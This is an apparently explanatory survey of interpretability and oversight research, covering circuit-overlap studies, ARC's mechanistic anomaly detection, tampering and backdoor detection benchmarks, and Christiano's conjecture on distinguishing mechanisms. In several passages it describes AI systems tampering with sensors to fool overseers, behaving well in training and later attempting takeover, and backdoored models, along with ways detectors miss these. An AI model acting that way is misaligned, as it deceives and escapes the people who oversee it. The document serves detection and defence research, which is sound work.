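Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can differ considerably even when they perform the same computation. They used a copying task that doesn't require understanding meaning. The model receives five random words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to output the target. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control that drew on all four.

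They ran the ACDC search three times for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words had more connections. Both results could mean that the models treat rare and common words differently, but the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even two circuits from the same band shared only a little over half of their connections.

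To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions (the common core) and added those found in only one. If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much, while the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the connections' own condition. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the accuracy the common core lacked.

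Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. They attribute it to redundancy, which allows ACDC to keep different connections, so small differences between inputs can change which ones it keeps. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Connections added for one band helped the other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own.

A method that never finds specialization would have produced the same results, so they also tested their method on networks with two known routes. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies an answer from the prompt. Under the other, it ignores the prompt and recalls the answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying,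 while ablating the MLPs in those layers damaged only recall.

The circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (a transfer of −6%). This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, but two routes that overlap so little are an easy case, and routes that share half their components would be a harder test.

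Some of their evidence is weaker. They swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models and close to the end in the other two. That late in the network, the vector may already hold the finished answer, and the swap would then work even if different mechanisms had produced it.

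The original condition also kept a small accuracy advantage in every model, between 0.016 and 0.029. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, and they regard it as a by-product of the usual ablation method. However, the three largest models hardly worked with zeros, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Any specialization by word frequency is probably slight, at least at the level of connections between whole components.

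### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers reject the assumption that a single search finds the only circuit for a task, but they disagree about what differences between circuits mean. Rai and colleagues take low overlap as supporting evidence for different mechanisms, and they group examples by which connections matter on each. Bayat Makou and colleagues found overlaps of about 0.37 between circuits that they think perform the same computation, which is lower than the median of 0.45 for Rai and colleagues' seven clearest pairs. The models and search methods differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

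Failed transfer is better evidence, but it also has more than one explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as transfer in one direction, which was their most common result. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, but a harder variant may need more connections than a fixed limit allows.

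The seven pairs that failed in both directions are harder to explain this way, because neither circuit can contain the other. Redundancy doesn't easily explain them either, because if two routes were interchangeable, a circuit with either one should work on both variants.

The search method leaves some doubt about these results. Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Many of the circuits Rai and colleagues found did well on an easier measure, the logit difference between two answers, but poor circuits could still fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Rai and colleagues also set their margin for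 noise by resampling the test examples, which doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if the search were repeated on new data.

Both papers could also be right about their own cases. There is little reason to expect a network to copy rare and common words by different algorithms, but more reason to expect different computations for different sentence structures or positions in a list, which Rai and colleagues varied.

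Running the grouping method on Bayat Makou and colleagues' data would show whether its groups correspond to different computations. The method should not separate copying prompts with rare words from those with common words. On the six small transformers with two known routes, it should separate the prompts by rule. If it also separated rare from common words, its groups elsewhere could also fail to reflect different computations.

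The seven pairs need a different test, the one that confirmed the two routes in the small transformers. Researchers would repeat the circuit search several times for each variant and keep the components that appear consistently for one variant and not the other. They would then ablate each set in the full network. If each ablation damages only its own variant, the network uses different mechanisms. If both ablations damage both variants about equally, the two circuits are more likely to be samples of one mechanism. If neither does any damage, a backup may have taken over, and the test would have to include the backup too.

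Even equal damage wouldn't rule out different computations, because the same head can carry different information on different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. To check for this, researchers would need to choose inputs on which the proposed computations would produce different outputs, then swap activations between the variants at a middle layer, before the model has finished computing the answer.

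## Checking whether a behaviour occurs for its usual reason

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether the usual computation produced an output, not every computation that could have. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is an attempt to check this. It starts from a set of inputs on which a behaviour occurs for a trusted reason, and flags a new input if the same behaviour occurs for a different reason. Researchers don't have to list the other reasons in advance, so the method could in principle catch one they haven't thought of.

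### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of ARC set out the idea in 2022, using the earlier vault example. The model predicts the same pictures whether the diamond stays in the vault, someone tampers with the cameras, or someone leaves a fake in its place, so we can't tell from the pictures alone which outcome the prediction is based on.

ARC's plan starts with a training set in which the diamond actually stayed in place. The researcher looks for an explanation, π, of how the model's weights lead it to predict an unchanging picture on those inputs. For a model that simulates physics, π might be that the cameras receive light reflected from an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement doesn't change. On a new input, the researcher checks whether π still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same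 but the arrangement of atoms changes, so π no longer applies. Even a perfect replica would fail the check. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas the swap is a large disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement as it was.

Christiano admitted that ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation". The group was trying to develop one from *heuristic arguments*, which estimate what a computation does without proving it. He thought causal scrubbing might also work.

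The same question arises in more ordinary settings, and ARC lists several behaviours of language models that have two possible causes:

- A character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. Either the model doesn't know the answer, or it represents the character as ignorant or lying.
- The model writes that one event happened at 12:03 pm and another at 12:04 pm. Either it represents them as a minute apart, or it represents the later one as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the earlier one.
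- Someone asks whether at least one of two statements is true, and the model says "yes". Either it represents statement 1 as true, or it represents statement 2 as true.

In the last case, a simple OR, the answer is "yes" if at least one of two statements is true. If statement 1 is true and statement 2 is false in all the trusted examples, a detector should flag a "yes" that depends on statement 2, even though it is harmless. If both statements are true, the detector should not flag the answer, because the usual reason is enough to explain it.

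### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things with unusual measurements. Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, illustrated the ordinary kind in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, using a factory that measures each widget and rejects any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual reasoning behind an output. Suppose a network learned to add small numbers and now adds larger ones by the same method. The input is unusual but the computation is not, so the detector should not flag it. A familiar-looking input can also trigger an unfamiliar computation.

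In *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman gives two reasons why simply looking for outliers among the network's activations may not be enough. This method treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the output far more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that isn't a linear function of the activations.

A test based on averages and correlations can completely miss an anomalous input. Suppose three activations a, b and c are each +1 or −1, and their product is +1 on every trusted input. Suppose also that the four combinations that satisfy this, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), are equally common. Then each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A new input gives (−1, −1, −1), whose product is −1. The test finds nothing odd, because each value is common and the input is exactly as far from the average as every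 trusted input.

Neyman proposes finding features, such as a product of three activations, that explain why the model does well on the trusted inputs, and using only those features to predict how well it does on the new input. If they correctly predict the high score, the usual reasons are enough to explain it. If the model does well but the features don't predict it, something else must have contributed, and the detector raises an alarm.

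### When the explanation has many reasons

A large model probably has many reasons for predicting a steady picture, and a realistic training set may contain a few undetected cases of tampering. The full explanation π will then include tampering among its reasons, and the researcher won't know which reason it is. ARC proposes a cautious rule. In its simplest version, the reasons never overlap, and reason k produces the behaviour with probability pₖ on the training set.

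1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of bad reasons in the training set.
2. Form *sub-explanations*, each of which keeps some of the reasons in π and leaves out the rest.
3. Call a sub-explanation *plausibly good* if the reasons it keeps account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the training set.
4. On a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the smallest share of the behaviour. That share is the input's score.

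A low score means the researcher could discard the reason for the behaviour on this input and still explain nearly everything in the training set. Bad reasons can also be discarded this way, so the rule treats any low-scoring reason as bad.

Suppose the diamond appears safe for four reasons. On most nights nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.70), and on most others a locked door stops the thief (0.2994). Occasionally a guard dog scares the thief away (0.0005), and very occasionally someone tampers with the cameras (0.0001). With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good sub-explanation must account for at least 0.999 of the cases. "No attempt" and "locked door" together account for 0.9994, so they pass by themselves, and every other plausibly good set contains both of them. This table gives the score of a new input on which a single reason is at work:

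| Reason at work | Probability in training | Score, ε = 0.001 | Score, ε = 0.0003 | Score, ε = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locked door | 0.2994 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard dog | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At ε = 0.001, the rule flags both the tampering and the harmless guard dog. Lowering ε to 0.0003 stops it from flagging the dog, because a set without the dog now explains too little. Lowering ε to 0.00005 stops it from flagging the tampering too, which is why ε can't be lower than the true probability of bad reasons. In this example, the rule flags only the tampering when ε is at least 0.0001 and less than 0.0005. A researcher who doesn't know these probabilities can't simply pick a value in that range, and if the dog were rarer than the tampering, no value would work.

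Christiano considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and in this example they occur on only 5 inputs in 10,000. But their number depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasons. Suppose it splits "no attempt" into 1,000 kinds of quiet night, each with probability 0.0007. At ε = 0.001, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, so the rule would flag every quiet night. ARC gives an extreme example where a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. ARC suggests either using a smaller ε, which requires cleaner training data, or having the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

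The division into reasons can't be arbitrary either. ARC wants the choice of a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could accept or reject individual cases, there would always be a plausibly good one that left out the input being tested.

### A new defence can look like tampering

False alarms become a more serious problem when the AI does something good that never happened in training. ARC illustrates this with a causal graph in which each node is the OR of its parents. Written as rules, the graph is:

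```
diamond safe         = no theft attempted  OR  clever defence stops the thief
camera looks normal  = diamond safe        OR  thief tampers with sensors
plate looks normal   = diamond safe        OR  thief tampers with sensors
```

The diamond sits on a pressure plate. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the explanation of the normal readings always depends on no theft having been attempted. Suppose a thief now arrives and the AI stops the theft in a way nobody has seen before. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so a detector that only compares reasons will flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. ARC thinks such a detector may therefore flag too much.

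Christiano thought the approach was still worth pursuing. Even an AI that could act only through familiar mechanisms might do so more skillfully than any human. If the aim is to catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns harmful later, it may be acceptable to flag every new situation for people to review.

He also proposed fixing this with a second sensor. With only one sensor, "the usual reason for this reading" could refer to any point on the causal path, such as "no theft attempted" or "diamond safe". Two sensors narrow it down because their causal histories meet at "diamond safe". Both readings come from that point when nobody attempts a theft or when a clever defence stops one, but not when a thief tampers with the sensors.

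To use this, ARC adds a requirement to the earlier rule. A sub-explanation must still account for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases where both sensors look normal, but it must also explain the camera reading and the plate reading separately on the new input. Among those that meet both conditions, the researcher looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors.

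- *After a clever defence*, the sub-explanation has to include the link from "clever defence" to "diamond safe", or it couldn't explain either reading. It also has to include the link from "diamond safe" to the agreement between the sensors, since that link explains the agreement in training. Together these links explain why the sensors agree now, so there is no alarm.
- *After tampering*, it has to include the links from tampering to the camera and from tampering to the plate. But it can omit the claim that tampering makes the two readings vary together, because hardly anything in training depended on that. The agreement is left unexplained, and the detector raises an alarm.

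The argument relies on the sensors varying together in training, so the data must include some cases where the diamond was really gone and both sensors showed it. Whether the repair works also depends on how researchers eventually define explanations and attributions. ARC postponed the repair until it had those definitions.

### How broad is the usual reason?

The hardest objections concern what "the same reason" means. Filan asked Xu about an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. Training covers only the first 40 days. Day 50 might not count as an anomaly, since the AI is still following the same plan. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour in training would have to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds,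 and the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI is about to do. Xu acknowledged that the same rule might also flag an AI trained before 2024 the first time it sees a 2024 date.

Xu divides the problem by whether new inputs come from the same source as the training set. If they do, he thinks it is practical to flag every mechanism that didn't appear in training. With a million clean examples, a mechanism that never appeared probably occurs in no more than about one in a million inputs, so false alarms should be about that rare. This is right for any single mechanism, but many rare ones can add up. If 100,000 harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million inputs, a million examples will miss about 37% of them, and about 3.7% of new inputs will use one that the training set missed. So even when the source is the same, the false alarm rate depends on how well the AI's many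 ways of handling events reduce to a few general methods.

When the inputs come from a different source, Xu hopes that a well-behaved AI will keep applying the general methods it learned. For example, an AI journalist that has never seen a coup can still describe what the cameras show. Filan doubted that this would be enough, because army commanders facing a mutiny have to think about problems they never considered before. Someone learning chess may be reasoning as usual at some very general level, but at that level, so is an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

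David Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, reaches a similar conclusion after working at ARC for more than a year. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition could count this as the usual reason the diamond stays in place but count camera tampering as an unusual one. ARC's other researchers agree that such events would cause false alarms, but they expect false alarms only in outlandish situations, whereas Matolcsi expects them whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, because there is no working algorithm whose false alarms one could count.

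A definition of the usual reason can also be too broad. If an AI always does whatever best serves its long-term power, it behaves well in training and later betrays people for the same reason. A detector based on this definition will not flag the betrayal as unusual.

To avoid this vagueness, ARC has often assumed a slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U that has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from T's, and the detector must catch it in about the time U takes, without running T. Matolcsi thinks this makes the question clearer but no easier to answer. For example, T might search every line of play in a chess position while U finds a good move almost immediately. They will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in T's search.

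### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal for distinguishing new defences from tampering relies on the fact that partial tampering usually makes the sensors disagree. If a researcher removes half of an honest AI's planned actions, the thief may get the diamond, in which case every camera shows an empty vault. If the AI was instead planning to tamper with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing that it has gone. A researcher could therefore use the predictive model to predict what the cameras would show after various subsets of the planned actions, and treat disagreement between the cameras after any subset as a sign of tampering.

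Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has four doubts about it. First, nobody has worked out how to do it, or why ARC's explanations would be the right tool. Second, the number of subsets is enormous (a plan with 20 actions has about a million), though he expects an efficient search could handle that. Third, if the AI delegates the tampering to other people, deleting some of its own actions may not produce a contradiction. ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the hired people will reach one of the cameras, rather than physical actions. His fourth doubt is about this answer. An honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the model should predict if someone deletes that fact.

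His remaining doubt is about a thief who tampers with the cameras. If the AI honestly protects both the diamond and the cameras, deleting half its actions leaves some cameras exposed. The thief alters those, the camera feeds no longer match, and the detector attributes the tampering to the AI. ARC accepts this weakness and, as of 2025, had no solution.

### ARC's direction in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made anomaly detection less central to its work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists it as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner" while the group works on understanding why models perform well. Its author, an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has yet turned the hope that it will work into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how the method would work. Many colleagues remain optimistic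 that it is possible.

Current research is on *mechanistic estimators*, which use a network's weights to estimate some property of its behaviour without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. ARC has one that estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on a sample of them. An estimator for a trained network would also need advice about the structure that training put into the weights. ARC hopes to use such advice to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never does so in testing, and then to train the model to lower that estimate.

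In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes two bets behind this plan. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

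This approach partly replaces asking "is this the usual reason?" with estimating probabilities. In Christiano's example, a chess program sometimes stops trying to win. An estimator's predicted chance of winning would drop in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever "trying" contributes, although the estimator would never report that the program isn't trying. Similarly, one could estimate how likely it is that people investigating an incident would find something that looks badly wrong. The diamond problem still arises in cases where even an investigation would find nothing. Christiano would like to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regular patterns in our observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls it "far from a complete story".

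### A benchmark with fake diamonds

Researchers at Redwood Research built an early benchmark for tests on real networks without waiting for the theory. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes its four datasets, one of which turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, then a "protector" and a "robber" take turns making changes. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". An example with three positive measurements is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone.

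The 5,000 trusted programs use only simple actions that never falsify the measurements. Another 20,000 also use harder actions, and 10% of these are fake positives, but the detector's designer isn't told which. The detector is scored on how well it ranks real positives above fake ones, using AUROC (the same measure as CoAx's ROC-AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the maximum performance. The benchmark tests whether a detector can detect that the diamond is really there, which differs slightly from detecting whether the model predicted the measurements for the usual reason. In half of the generated programs, the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive, but at least one would have been positive even without the diamond. In these overdetermined cases, a diamond detector and a tampering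 detector can reasonably give different results. The researchers kept these cases in the training data but left them out of the validation set.

### The same answer for a different reason

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to the original question. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

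A typical detector measures how far an activation vector h lies from the trusted average μ, allowing for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where Σ is the covariance of the trusted activations. Other detectors used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. These are average AUROCs over all the detectors for some of the tasks:

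| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was good on arithmetic but often no better than chance on the other tasks, and no detector worked on every task with both models. The detectors failed on hemispheres with Llama because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. It did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed there. When the detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts, the best average score rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama.

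The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and these cases test whether a detector can distinguish two reasons for the same output. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these cases and 0.79 on cases where the faulty rule gave a wrong answer. For Llama, the scores were 0.75 and 0.71. The detector therefore wasn't relying only on wrong answers.

The detectors may not have been responding to the faulty reasoning either. Their performance closely followed how well a straight boundary could separate the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. A detector could score well by identifying the kind of character in the prompt, without detecting anything about how the model worked out the answer. Johnston and colleagues had suspected this in an earlier version with only two names, and on most tasks detection got worse when they added more. The larger set of names makes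 this shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out, because fine-tuning taught the models to sort the names into those two groups.

Detectors that used attention heads' effects on the answer were worse overall than the activation-based detectors, but in some cases they did modestly better than chance when the activation-based detectors did not. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

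### Detecting backdoored inputs

Christiano suggested backdoors as a clean first test. A *backdoored* model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, so researchers know that it has two mechanisms and can easily check whether a detector can separate them.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect backdoored inputs without examining activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the network by adding small changes to its weights, then record how each change affects the loss on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An invented example with four altered copies of an image classifier shows the idea:

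| Input that the network labels "airplane" | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted photo of an airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New photo of an airplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Photo of a frog with the trigger | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The losses on the two airplanes have a correlation of 1, while those on the trusted airplane and the frog have a correlation of 0. The basic score of a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs z,

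score(x) = mean over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the label that the original network gave x. Using the network's own label means that nobody has to know the right answer. A low score suggests that none of the mechanisms behind the trusted inputs can account for the output.

Keenan and colleagues expect the correlation to be low because a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on directions in weight space along which the network can change without affecting its normal answers. In practice, however, the two mechanisms share some of these directions.

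For image classifiers, the researchers report a Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is half of (1 + the fall in the backdoor's success rate − the fall in normal accuracy). Using no defence scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset, with the trigger in 5% of the training images, the best version of their method averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. With the trigger in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither did much better than no defence. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold at the value that gave the best rating, which someone using the detector on unlabelled inputs couldn't do.

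The results for language models look even better. With a simple trigger word in Gemma 2 2B, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while the best activation-based detector ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.98 and the best activation-based detector 0.76. On a model whose training had made its backdoor harder to detect in the activations, the method scored 1.00 and the detector 0.91. With the simple trigger in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored about 0.99.

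These language models answered a trigger with a fixed hostile phrase that normal prompts never produced, so the output alone would have revealed the backdoor. The image tests are more relevant here because a frog with the trigger and a real airplane both get the label "airplane". In a model trained on small colour photos, backdoored images formed a group clearly separate from normal images with the same label. Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to quirky models like EleutherAI's and found that it separated prompts by the character's rule as well as by the answer's wording.

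The method also picked out photos from a completely different dataset, which Keenan and colleagues count as a strength. For ARC's purposes it is also a warning, because an unfamiliar but harmless input can get the same low correlation as a backdoored one, which is a small-network version of Matolcsi's nanobot problem.

Using such a detector would require a set of inputs whose mechanisms someone already trusts, and much more computation than a test on activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then running their own only on the inputs it flags. They also suggest setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of trusted inputs cause an alarm. If 1 input in 10,000 were anomalous and the detector caught 95% of those, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. People would have to investigate the other 499 too, and most of them would be the usual behaviour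 occurring for its usual reason.

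## Whether different computations can always be told apart efficiently

A detector that checks whether a behaviour occurs for its usual reason can work only if there is a reasonably fast way to tell that reason from the others. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Christiano, ARC, 2022) examines whether such a way always exists. It sets out the conjecture that, for any function f that can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient procedure can determine which mechanism was responsible for f(x) = 1 on a given input x. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The procedure may use random numbers and make rare mistakes.

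For C(x) = A(x) OR B(x), the procedure is to compute A(x) and B(x). The conjecture is much stronger because it also covers functions in which neither mechanism is a separate part that we could look up.

### What a failure would rule out

Patching, attribution graphs and trained classifiers are all procedures for determining which mechanism a network used on a given input. If no efficient procedure can distinguish two mechanisms, none of these can do it efficiently either. Understanding the network better wouldn't help, because a researcher might know exactly how both mechanisms work and still have no efficient way to tell which one produced a particular output.

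Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) describes a case where researchers have perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations. They could normally train a classifier on these labels, but even perfect labels don't help if no efficient discriminator exists. The article distinguishes the conjecture that researchers can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish the mechanisms (*tractability of explanation*) from the conjecture that they can efficiently find a discriminator (*tractability of discrimination*). Discrimination is the more basic requirement, since a classifier might succeed even where nobody can find an explanation.

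### A primality test that some composite numbers pass

Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test, which checks whether a whole number n is prime. The test takes a random whole number a below n, calculates aⁿ, and divides the result by n, and n passes if the remainder is a. When a = 2, the number 5 passes because 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 2, but 6 fails because 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 4. Primes pass for every a, and repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even when n has hundreds of digits.

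For most composite numbers, a few random tries will find an a for which the number fails. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, and there are only 43 below one million, compared with 78,498 primes.

To see why 561 passes, we need one fact about primes. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The same is true of a raised to any multiple of p − 1. For 561, the relevant exponent is 560:

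| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the primes 3, 11 and 17 that does not divide a, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. So a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by all three primes, and therefore by 561.

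A prime n passes because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides itself. The composite number 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561, all happen to divide 560. The test's output is the same for both mechanisms.

In 1899, the mathematician Alwin Korselt described exactly which composite numbers n always pass. They have no repeated prime factor, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. Checking this condition directly requires factoring n, which is slow for large numbers. For decades, mathematicians could explain why primes and these composites pass, but had no fast, reliable way to tell which kind a given large number was.

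### How the Miller–Rabin test exposes 561

The Miller–Rabin test, from the 1970s, solved this by looking at how the calculation reaches its result. For n = 561, first write 560 as 16 × 35. Then calculate 2³⁵ and square it four times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 561:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The last remainder is 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test with a = 2. But the sequence 263, 166, 67, 1 shows that 561 is composite, because 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime and b² leaves a remainder of 1, then n divides b² − 1 = (b − 1)(b + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so b can only be 1 or n − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

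The number 67 behaves this way because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or 11, but 16 when divided by 17, which is equivalent to −1. Any number equivalent to 1 or −1 modulo each of these three primes has a square that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by their product, 561. There are 2³ = 8 such numbers below 561, whereas only two numbers below an odd prime have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by that prime.

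Of the 560 possible bases for 561, only 10 fail to show that it is composite, so base 2 was not an especially lucky choice. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail, so testing a few dozen random bases makes a mistake extremely unlikely. An efficient discriminator therefore exists, and the Fermat test is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

### Finding the discriminator

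The Miller–Rabin test adds only a few steps to the Fermat test, but they rely on a fact about square roots of 1 that nothing in the Fermat test suggests. Christiano worries that training could find something like the Fermat test without being able to find the discriminator. Any automatic method for getting from the test to the discriminator would have to rediscover mathematics that people lacked until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers.

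Although Carmichael numbers are rare, someone who searches for a number with an additional property may still find one. Suppose a program looks for a number above 3 that passes the Fermat test for every a and is divisible by 3. No prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so the program can return only Carmichael numbers, such as 561. Likewise, an AI that searches for actions with good predicted results may find some whose results only look good, even if such actions were very rare in training.

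Because the AI can predict how the results of its actions will look, it can find actions whose results only look good. One could object that this is just a lack of ability, since the AI doesn't know that the results only look good. Christiano accepts that in some sense it doesn't know, but the actions could do just as much harm.

Some discriminators are much easier to derive. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some with a minus sign, and each product takes one number from every row and column. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. The determinant can be zero because every product contains a zero, as with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), or because the products cancel, as with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6). Replacing all the non-zero entries with random numbers and recalculating the determinant distinguishes the two cases. The new determinant will almost certainly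 be non-zero if the original products cancelled, and will still be zero if they all contained a zero.

Christiano hopes that something similar could work for primality. If randomising a few parts of the Fermat test produced a better test, the better test might be no harder to find than the original. The most promising candidate is a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a in the Fermat test with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once we drop multiples of n. For example, (1 + X)³ = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, which reduces to 1 + X³. For n = 4, we get 1 + 2X² + X⁴, and the extra term shows that 4 is composite. To keep the calculation short for large n, the test also treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r. Nobody has shown how to get from the Fermat test to this one automatically.

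### Benton's two readings

In a reply to Christiano, a commenter named Benton pointed out that "we can distinguish the mechanisms" could mean either of two things:

- *Existence*: there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input x and determines which mechanism the model M used on it.
- *Findability*: there is an efficient algorithm that takes the model M and produces a program, which then determines efficiently which mechanism M used on any x.

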